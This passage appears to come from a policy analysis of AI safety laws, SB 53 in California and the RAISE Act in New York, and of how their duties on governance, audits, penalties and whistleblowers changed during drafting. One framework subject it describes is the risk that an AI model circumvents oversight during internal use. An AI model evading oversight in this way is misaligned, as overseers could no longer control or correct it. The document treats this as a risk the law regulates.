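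Newsom's complaint about evidence outlasted his other objections. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), discussing SB 53, explained the veto as a response to the "evidence dilemma", in which early action on weak evidence may prove useless but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Newsom had not used that term, which comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The committee did not mention his objections about smaller models or the setting in which a model is used. SB 53 kept a compute threshold and added a revenue test, which made it even less likely than the vetoed bill to cover the small, specialized models he had worried about.

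### The governor's experts and their use of history

In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to advise the state on guardrails for generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft report in March 2025, collected comments and issued the final version on June 17. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie.

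Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, take no position on any particular bill. They count theory, simulation and the history of other industries as evidence. Newsom had asked for empirical analysis, and a strict reading of that request might have meant waiting for models to cause harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed.

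The expert report's longest historical cases are the early internet, the tobacco industry and the energy industry. The tobacco case shows most clearly how the report uses history to support disclosure.

Strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, the first federal rule required a warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for a single line and fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Much of what they knew came out only through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to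 $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a company often knows more than anyone else about the dangers of its product and has a financial reason to keep quiet, so the law should make it share that knowledge early. They argue that outsiders also need a way to check what companies claim, because tobacco companies managed to confuse the public even about research that anyone could read. They call this combination of disclosure and outside checks "trust but verify". They say they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

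The tobacco case is a good argument for publishing research findings, but a weaker one for publishing an account of internal governance. A tobacco company in 1960 could have truthfully described its research committee, named the chair and explained the reporting lines without revealing what the committee had found. The warning label also shows how disclosure can go wrong, since the companies complied with a rule they had helped to weaken. A legally designated health officer might not have done much better, because that person would have worked for the same employer.

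Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given policymakers the energy industry's evidence on global warming in time to act on it. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

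Bommasani and colleagues' shorter examples of successful regulation, however, worked mainly by telling people what to do. These examples are seat belts, building codes and pesticide controls. California's building code sets the maximum height of a stair at 7.5 inches. Bommasani and colleagues call such standards "extremely prescriptive" and observe that people still build homes every day. The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt. In both cases, legislators could draw on experience of what worked. The historical chapters therefore support direct rules as well as disclosure, depending on how much is known.

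### Who would check the companies

Bommasani and colleagues want developers to publish the risks they have found, the measures they take against them and how the two are connected. They also want to see the "safety cases", or structured arguments, that developers use to justify their decisions. They cite the 2024 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which major developers averaged 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about measures to reduce them.

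The California Report on Frontier AI Policy identifies five main subjects for disclosure: how developers acquire data, their safety practices, their security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models on the wider economy and society. Who makes decisions inside the company is not a separate item, though disclosures about safety practices might reveal some of this. The list has no obvious counterpart to the "internal governance practices" that SB 53 later included.

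The third-party assessment section of the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues is mostly about testing models. Outside researchers are more numerous than a company's own testers, more varied in background and less dependent on the company's money. But many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so researchers who do it risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection, an idea the report supports.

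Such protection would do little to expose a failure of governance. A researcher with access to a model can discover that it helps with a dangerous pathogen, but not that the chief executive overruled the safety officer who tried to hold it back. An auditor with access to company records might. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that some information could go to a certified auditor or a government agency instead of the public, and they count third-party auditing among the lessons of history. The Assembly committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required developers to have an auditor check every year, from 2030, whether they were following their own protocols. The committee presented this requirement as putting the experts' recommendations into effect, so it evidently read them as supporting more than disclosure.

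The discussion of whistleblowers is the part most directly concerned with companies' internal governance. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law. An employee who reported this might have no protection, because whistleblower laws tend to cover reports of illegal conduct. They suggest that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a broader range of risky behavior. They also raise the question of whether to cover contractors, which would improve accountability but cost more.

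Anthropic's narrower proposal for SB 1047 would have covered a breach of the company's protocol, but not an employee who saw a serious danger the protocol had failed to anticipate.

### From thin evidence to disclosure

Supporters of starting with disclosure argue that experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models are and which safeguards work, so a law that requires a particular safeguard may require the wrong one. They add that early choices are hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues cite the internet, whose designers built its basic protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another, leaving security weaknesses that lasted for decades. Supporters also argue that disclosure adds relatively little work for companies, which already produce much of the information for their own use, and gives legislators better evidence for later rules.

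This argument is strong when applied to tests and safeguards, and Anthropic's trouble applying its own policy supports it. It is much weaker when applied to a duty to put someone in charge. Somebody has to make sure staff carry out the safety plan, whether the main danger turns out to be biological weapons, cyberattacks or something else. SB 1047 let the company choose that person, so it is hard to see what bad practice the duty could have locked in.

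The duty to make an executive responsible for compliance even fits Anthropic's own idea of adaptable regulation. In its August letter, Anthropic listed "procedural requirements that require a safety process without prescribing what is in it" among the acceptable forms. When it later endorsed SB 53, it contrasted that bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, but this duty is not a technical mandate. A legislature can also require both disclosure and designation, as SB 1047 did.

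Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that laws compelling companies to disclose information may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are more likely to uphold such a law if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. Requiring a company to state who approves a release would probably meet that test more easily than requiring its opinion of its catastrophic risks. A duty to appoint someone mostly avoids the problem, because it regulates conduct rather than speech.

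Nobody publicly attacked the senior-personnel duty, so nobody published a reason for preferring disclosure to it. The best case for disclosure has to be inferred from the experts' more general argument. A bare duty to designate someone is easy to satisfy on paper. An effective duty would have to address the officer's authority, independence and access to the board, and there is little evidence about which arrangements work in an AI company. If developers first describe what they do, legislators can compare the results and later require the better arrangements.

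This is a reasonable case for postponing detailed rules about the officer's powers, but not for dropping the simple duty in the meantime. It also depends on legislators returning to the subject. In August 2024, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, that is, from August 2026. It warned in the same letter that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval, so it also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes.

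Bommasani and colleagues discuss a similar danger, "transparency washing", in which disclosure leads to no real change. They answer that publication lets journalists, researchers and officials pressure companies, especially if there is a concrete plan for analyzing the information and basing later decisions on it.

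## SB 53: describe your governance and follow the description

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer chooses its own governance arrangements, but it can owe up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow the ones it has published.

### Four verbs

The main duty, in section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including internal governance. The California Legislature defined the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. This definition is close to SB 1047's definition of a safety and security protocol.

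Under SB 53, a company can fail separately to write, implement, comply with or publish its framework. A company that runs a careful safety program but never puts it on paper has not written a framework. If it describes a review committee but never appoints the members, it has not implemented the framework. If it appoints the committee and consults it on two releases but skips it on the third, it has not complied. If it keeps the document only on an internal server, it has not published it.

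"Implement" and "comply with" overlap, and the July 2025 draft had only "implement". The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, described that draft as requiring developers to "write, publish, and follow" their protocols, so it evidently took "implement" to include following them. Adding "comply with" still helps, because a company could otherwise have argued that it had implemented its framework by setting up the procedures, and that one lapse did not change that. The summary at the front of the final law still omits "comply with", but the penalty clause covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

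### The subjects that bear on governance

Five of the ten subjects are mainly technical: standards, capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and incident response. The other five affect who decides and who checks. The developer must describe how it approaches:

- (4) reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- (5) using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards;
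- (6) revisiting and updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update;
- (9) "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes";
- (10) the catastrophic risks that arise when its own staff use its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Item 9 is the only one that mentions governance, and it specifies no role, body or rank. A company could answer it with a chief safety officer, a committee of engineers or the ordinary chain of managers. The item covers only practices that ensure "implementation of these processes", which presumably means the processes in the rest of the list. An employee who makes sure that tests happen on time fits that description well, but an executive who decides whether the results are good enough for a release fits item 4 better.

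But item 4 does not require the company to name that executive. It presupposes a decision in which the company reviews its assessments. A company could write that it reviews all risk assessments before deployment without saying whether the reviewers can stop the release. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation, so sending a model to outside testers doesn't count. It does not define "extensively", so companies might disagree about whether a hundred engineers writing code with a new model is extensive use.

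Item 10 comes with a reporting duty. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and the state can learn about a model from them before the public has heard of it.

Item 5 concerns outside checks on risks and safeguards, not audits of whether the company follows its own rules. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, though it seems permissible to report that none did.

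Item 6 could matter more for governance than its wording suggests. A chief executive who rewrites the framework alone puts the company in breach only if the company has promised that its board will approve every change.

### Whether a company could describe having almost no governance

In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer might be allowed to publish a framework stating that it has no internal governance practices. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, likewise found that the law specifies no standards or methods for the framework, although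 it requires companies to follow the ones they choose.

The statute is less permissive than the committee's summary. Instituting a practice means setting it up, so a company that has set nothing up has no approach to describe. The law also defines a framework as protocols to manage risk, so a page stating that the company has none would arguably not be a framework. The attorney general could then sue for failure to publish "a compliant document". Legislators also removed some looser wording. The July draft referred to "the extent to which, and how" a developer would use third parties, while the final text refers only to using them.

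A flat denial would therefore probably break the law, but a company could probably comply with a minimal arrangement. For example, it could write that its chief executive is responsible for making sure staff follow the framework, and that managers report problems to the chief executive. This is a practice meant to ensure implementation. The attorney general might argue that "ensure" requires a practice that could work, and that argument could succeed against a company whose only practice was an annual reminder email. It would be harder to use against a company with a plausible but weak chain of command, because SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care.

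The legislature seems to have known that disclosure would not be enough. In its last finding, it states its intent "to create more transparency" and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the finding creates no duty to do so. None of the sixteen findings discusses how a company should organize itself.

### What gives the description force

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer is liable for a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue.

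Under SB 53, a company that skips a promised review can owe a penalty even if the attorney general does not show that anyone was harmed. Under SB 1047, a company that did so without causing harm or imminent danger would have faced a court order and legal fees but no compute-based penalty. However, SB 53's penalty section does not mention injunctions, so it offers no direct way to make a company hold the reviews it has promised.

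The $1 million maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and it is negligible for the largest developers. The law does not specify how to count violations. If a company released three models without the committee review it had promised, the attorney general could presumably claim three violations. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* divides the maximum penalty by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. That calculation is misleading because the penalty is for breaching a disclosure or compliance duty, and SB 53 leaves a company's duties under other laws in place. But it does show that a company concerned only with the penalty would have little financial reason to keep an expensive promise.

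The penalty section names only large frontier developers. It sets no penalty for smaller ones that neglect their own, lighter duties.

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. The law makes an exception for honest mistakes, as long as the developer had reasonable grounds for what it said. If a spokesperson announced that the safety committee had reviewed a model because the committee's chair mistakenly said so, the statement would probably qualify for this exception. It might not if the spokesperson had sincerely assumed the review took place without asking anyone. The exception covers only statements, so the company would still have departed from its framework by skipping the review.

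A large developer can't avoid the ban by saying nothing, at least when it releases a model. The transparency report it publishes with each new frontier model must summarize the risk assessments it made under the framework and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework's requirements. No officer has to sign the report, whereas SB 1047 would have required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance and explain how they had checked it.

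Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can change them, but they must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as their models become more capable or competition intensifies. That is broadly right, but a company could remove a required review from its framework on Monday, release a model without it on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the company had to comply with the version on its website, or that leaving the old version there misled the public. The law doesn't settle which version applies until the new one is published.

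A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These grounds fit descriptions of network security better than descriptions of committees, but a company might claim that its decision rules are trade secrets. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the unredacted protocol. SB 53 has no such clause, so the attorney general would presumably need an investigation or a lawsuit to see the redacted text.

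### The reporting channel that every large developer must have

SB 53 kept one structural requirement from SB 1047 in a narrower form. Under section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code, large frontier developers must run a reasonable internal channel for anonymous reports. A "covered employee" can use it to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

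A developer that breaks its own framework violates state law. If a chief executive overrules a committee whose approval the framework requires, a member of the testing team can report that as a violation. The duty to comply with the framework largely closes the gap in whistleblower protection that the governor's experts pointed out.

The developer must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. Since the report can be anonymous, the developer needs a way to reply without knowing who the person is. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing, though the law does not expressly forbid it from doing so. The law also does not require the directors to discuss the reports or act on them.

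The $1 million penalty for breaches of the framework requirements does not apply to a developer that fails to provide the channel. Under the Labor Code provisions, a covered employee who sues can seek an injunction, and the court can award legal fees to a plaintiff who wins. Employees who do not work on critical risks have no right to use the anonymous channel, but California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation to the authorities.

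### The July draft

SB 53 began as a narrower bill. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, 2025, according to LegiScan, about three weeks before the governor's experts published their final report. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* reports that Senator Wiener's office then changed the bill to "more closely align" with the experts' recommendations. By July 8 the bill required disclosures, although its subject line still listed only whistleblowers, foundation models and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster.

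The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, includes that draft with the committee's amendments. The draft still used SB 1047's term "safety and security protocol". It required developers to describe the protocol's subjects "in specific detail", but those subjects did not include internal governance.

The draft would also have required the developer to publish, with each new model, the reasoning behind its decision to deploy, "the process by which the large developer arrived at that decision", and any limitations of the assessments it had used. In the July 8 text, this duty applied only if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk. The committee's amendments removed that condition, extending the duty to every covered release. The Secure AI Project traced the clause to the experts' recommendation that developers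 disclose the safety cases they use to justify their decisions.

This would probably have been more useful to an outsider than item 9. A standing description of a review committee does not show whether the committee met before a particular release. An account of how the company reached its decision might have shown that, and a company that left out an overruled objection would have risked making a misleading statement. However, the draft let a developer reuse an earlier answer if its rationale had not materially changed, so some accounts could have become boilerplate.

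The July amendments would have required yearly audits from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its protocol and identified any passages too unclear to judge. The audit team would have had to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in model safety. The developer would have given the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, and the auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the attorney general.

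The committee argued that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. It acknowledged concerns that the auditing industry was immature, and set the date at 2030 to give it four years to grow. It also thought that requiring audits would help create the market for them.

### The September cuts

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill on August 29 with amendments that weakened it, according to San Francisco Public Press, and another round of amendments on September 5 made dozens of changes. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came from discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a technology trade group. When the newspaper asked who was involved in individual edits and why,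 Wiener's office said it could not answer.

The committee's September analysis lists the cuts and gives one reason for all of them, "to address opposition concerns". Some match requests in a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. The committee's two analyses record no request for the others.

| Provision | July draft, with committee amendments | Law as signed | Request on record |
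|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject | Trade groups wanted more general descriptions |
| Internal governance | Not a subject | One of ten subjects | None |
| Release decisions | Published reasoning and process | Summaries of assessments, results, outside evaluators' involvement and other steps taken | Trade groups wanted to use existing model cards, with a high-level summary |
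| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on knowledge and danger | $1 million | None for the new cap |
| False statements | Ban on any that are material | Exception for good faith and reasonableness | Trade groups wanted the ban limited to intentional, or at most reckless, statements |
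| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Trade groups objected to defining contractors as employees |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state | General concerns about security |

The trade groups objected that detailed descriptions would help attackers. This is a good reason to keep cybersecurity details out of public documents, but it has little to do with naming the committee that approves a release. The groups also argued that a developer should not be "beholden" to a published safeguard if a better one became available. That is a fair concern about tests and safeguards, which change quickly. The September amendments addressed it by allowing more general descriptions, but they also added the words "comply with", which bound developers more clearly to what they published.

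The trade groups objected to calling contractors employees, which they thought would cause job classification problems later, and suggested the term "covered person" for both groups. The final text went further than their letter asked and excluded contractors altogether. It protects only employees who work on critical risks, while the July draft had also included corporate officers, board members and unpaid advisers. The committee noted that outside testers and auditors would lose protection as a result.

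The July committee took the $100 million revenue threshold from Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a proposal published nine days before the hearing, which offered the figure as an example. The committee wanted to spare smaller startups. It gave no separate reason for raising the figure to $500 million. The trade groups opposed judging developers by size at all, and they could cite the governor's experts, who had cautioned against such thresholds because small companies can build dangerous models.

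The final law reduced the maximum penalty only for the worst cases, although the committee describes the change as a reduction from $10 million to $1 million. In the July version, the $10 million maximum applied to a developer that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A developer that knowingly skipped a promised review without creating such a risk would have owed at most $100,000. If it skipped the review unknowingly, the maximum was $10,000, and it had 30 days to correct a first violation. The final law has a single cap of $1 million and no grace period, so the maximum penalty for an ordinary governance failure rose at least tenfold. In September, the trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

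Losing the audit probably mattered more than the size of the penalty. The attorney general can't sue over a skipped review until someone discovers it, and an auditor with access to internal records would have been well placed to do so. Without one, the state depends on employees, the company's own reports and whatever the attorney general can find. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor vote, cites an estimate that hiring enforcement staff might cost the Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would pay for only a small team.

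The committee's description of the bill became more modest over the summer. In July, it called SB 53 "light-touch" and wrote that the protocol would ensure a baseline standard of "safety practices". By September, it called the bill "very light-touch" and wrote that the framework would ensure a baseline standard of "transparency". Legislators also softened their findings, replacing "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks with "concern" that it could have capabilities that pose them.

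### Positions on the final bill

Supporters mostly defended disclosure as a way to make existing promises binding. Senator Wiener's office said SB 53 would codify companies' voluntary commitments and "establish a level playing field". Anthropic warned in its letter of support that without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency rules were an "evidence-generating policy" that could help legislators target later regulation.

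The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the July draft because it thought the documentation would take developers' time away from demonstrable harms. OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or international frameworks to count as compliance with California's rules. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, argued that OpenAI's complaints about stifled innovation looked weaker once the bill no longer required audits. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political action committee to resist regulation. In its signing announcement, the California Governor's Office (2025) describes the framework as an account of how a company has incorporated standards and best practices, which is only the first of the ten subjects the framework must cover.

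Nobody seems to have explained item 9. It is missing from the committee's list of September changes, which includes only changes that narrowed the bill, and from the committee's outline of what a framework must contain. The letters excerpted in the September analysis do not discuss it either.

Anthropic had by then proposed something more specific. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that Anthropic's July proposal would have required frameworks to identify the responsible corporate officers. A separate policy proposal from Anthropic calls for each developer to identify the officer "primarily accountable for the framework's implementation". This would be a disclosure requirement, but to comply, a company would need to have an accountable officer. SB 53 could have included it without prescribing any tests or safeguards.

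## New York's RAISE Act: from naming senior staff to describing governance in detail

RAISE as passed used nearly the same words about senior staff as SB 1047, but put them in a different place, the definition of a safety and security protocol. In the text that the New York State Senate printed in June 2025, section 1420(12) lists five things a protocol must do, and item (e) is to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". A developer had to implement a protocol that met this definition before deploying a frontier model.

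SB 1047 treated the designation as part of carrying out the developer's protocol, and the same clause mentioned monitoring and reporting. New York's text made the designation part of the protocol's contents, but no clause obliged the company or the person named to monitor whether staff followed the protocol or to report on it to anyone. If the responsible executive had resigned and the company had left the post empty for six months, the protocol would still have designated someone. The attorney general could have argued that a company does not "implement" a protocol when nobody holds the job it describes, and a court might well have agreed, but the argument would have been easier under SB 1047.

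Putting the designation in the protocol would have let the attorney general learn who was responsible, at least by job title, because the attorney general could request a copy with only the redactions federal law required. The public might not have learned this, because the developer could redact its published copy to protect employees' privacy. SB 1047 did not require a company to give the name to the attorney general or the public.

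Section 1421(2) would have banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the designated executive some influence inside the company, because an executive who opposed a release could have told the chief executive that it was illegal as well as against company policy. "Deploy" also included the company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and evaluation. The ban did not depend on the developer's own assessment of the risk, so the attorney general could have challenged a release that the company sincerely thought safe. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, instead describes the provision as a ban on releasing a model that the developer itself determines to be too dangerous.

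The attorney general could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, even if no one had been harmed. Because the definition of a protocol included the designation, a developer whose protocol designated nobody would arguably have had no valid protocol. Under SB 1047, the same omission would have led only to a court order unless it had caused harm or an imminent threat. New York therefore required less of the company but exposed it to a larger penalty. The amount depended on the severity of the violation, so a court would probably have ordered far less than $10 million for this omission alone.

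### The audit in the first version

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes the bill as inspired by SB 1047, and the two bills have similar governance clauses.

The March version required an independent audit every year. The auditor had to assess the developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel", the same test that SB 1047 had used. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and the developer had to publish it with redactions. As in California, no clause required the developer to give its senior personnel any power.

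The March version also required a protocol to be specific enough that a third party could readily tell whether the developer had followed it. A company had to write a protocol before it began training its first large model. That protocol could omit the testing procedures but had to designate senior personnel.

Legislators amended the bill twice before the vote, and Plural (2025), a legislative tracking service, dates the two reprints to May 16 and June 9. The June 9 version, which both chambers passed, no longer contained the audit, the section protecting whistleblowers, or the rule on checkable promises. MultiState reports that the audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. The passed text may retain a remnant of the rule on checkable promises in its requirement that the protocol "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the law. A third party has nothing to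 comply with, so the clause makes more sense as a badly shortened version of the March wording.

The bill that Hochul signed included neither the audit nor the whistleblower section, but some later summaries get this wrong. Cooley, for example, lists both among the provisions that the March 2026 amendment removed from the law.

The audit and whistleblower protection had been two of Bores's four original aims. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes the memo he released with the bill, which said developers should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The four aims did not include putting a senior person in charge, but that duty survived that spring's amendments.

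| | First version, March 2025 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior personnel | The protocol designates them | Same | No such duty |
| Description of governance | How the developer will fulfill its obligations under the act | None required | "In detail", as one of ten subjects |
| Outside audit | Every year, including internal controls | None | None |
| Release that creates an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
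| Attorney general's access to redacted text | Full text on request | On request, except what federal law protects | No clause |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

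### How California's text replaced New York's

The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on June 12, 2025, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The technology trade association NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it the same month, arguing in *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) that AI is a matter of interstate and international commerce and that a "harmful patchwork" of state laws would burden companies and disadvantage those based in New York.

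Hochul took six months to decide on the bill. By long custom, New York's legislature sends a bill to the governor only when the governor asks for it, and MultiState noted in June that a controversial bill could wait until the end of December. The delay gave the industry a milder text to recommend, because California enacted SB 53 in September.

The legislature delivered RAISE to Governor Kathy Hochul on December 9, according to Plural's *S 6953* (2025). She sent it back the same day with the whole text crossed out, according to people who spoke to Axios. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that the replacement was SB 53 almost word for word. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused. She has used chapter amendments on about one bill in seven, but they rarely replace a bill's entire text.

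AI companies and startups had been urging Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that industry groups that had held fundraisers for her pushed hard for the changes. That same week, Leading the Future, a political action committee that favors lighter AI rules, began running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress, claiming that RAISE would "crush jobs" and fail to keep people safe. Labor unions and civil rights groups supported the law.

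On December 11, two days after Hochul sent her rewrite, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The order's threats include Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. CIO Dive reports that the order gave the government 30 days to set up a litigation task force and named Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as a problem.

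Trump's order can't have prompted the rewrite, since Hochul had already sent it, though his plans were public by then. The order may have affected the bargaining that followed. The sponsors had a reason to accept most of the California text, since matching California's law would weaken opponents' complaints about a patchwork of state laws. A veto a few days after the order would have looked like giving in to Washington, which gave Hochul a reason to make a deal. Neither side has publicly described the order's effect on the talks. When Hochul signed the law on December 19, she presented it as a response to federal inaction. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, called the signing an apparent act of defiance.

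According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the talks seemed deadlocked at first, with Hochul treating the California text as her best offer and legislators refusing to accept so weak a bill. The legislators eventually kept her text but won several changes to it. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, instead of California's 15 days. A new state office would oversee the law and write rules. Companies would have to describe their safety measures in more detail.

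The amendments to RAISE removed the sponsors' threshold based on computing cost and their ban on unsafe deployments. The amended act requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, but an alarming result makes the release illegal only if the developer's own framework prohibits releasing the model in that case.

### The complaint about specificity

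Hochul explained the changes in an approval memorandum, which Berman and Oberfield quote. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed with the legislature to add frameworks with "standardized criteria" and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours.

Her complaint was fair for parts of the bill. RAISE as passed required "appropriate safeguards" and protections that would "appropriately reduce" risk, and it barred releases that posed an "unreasonable risk". Developers had to guess how a court would interpret those words. SB 53 at least lists ten subjects that a company's document must cover.

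The replacement is less specific about governance, though. A company can more easily tell whether it has designated a senior person to be responsible for compliance than whether it has adequately described how it handles "instituting internal governance practices". If Hochul had wanted a more specific duty, she could have asked for a definition of "senior" or a list of the person's tasks.

It seems more likely that New York dropped the duty to designate senior personnel as a side effect of copying SB 53, and that nobody in the negotiation was thinking about it. Hochul started from California's text, which had no such duty, and the sponsors used their bargaining power on other things. Axios and City & State New York both list what the sponsors lost, and neither mentions this duty. The sponsors didn't complain about losing it either.

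### What the sponsors and the companies said

Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Bores told City & State New York that it had moved beyond California's SB 53, which he called "merely a first step". Their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions of dollars trying to kill or weaken the bill. It lists the new office, the shorter deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the detailed safety plans as improvements on California's law.

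The companies welcomed the deal. Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, praised the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said the two states' laws should inspire Congress to build on them. The same article names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a backer of Leading the Future, which continued to oppose Bores.

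Both accounts of the deal are accurate but incomplete. For companies, the most important fact was that one set of documents might now satisfy both states. The sponsors could cite real additions, but only two have much to do with internal governance: the change in how a company must describe its practices, and the office's power to ask for more.

### "Handles" and "in detail"

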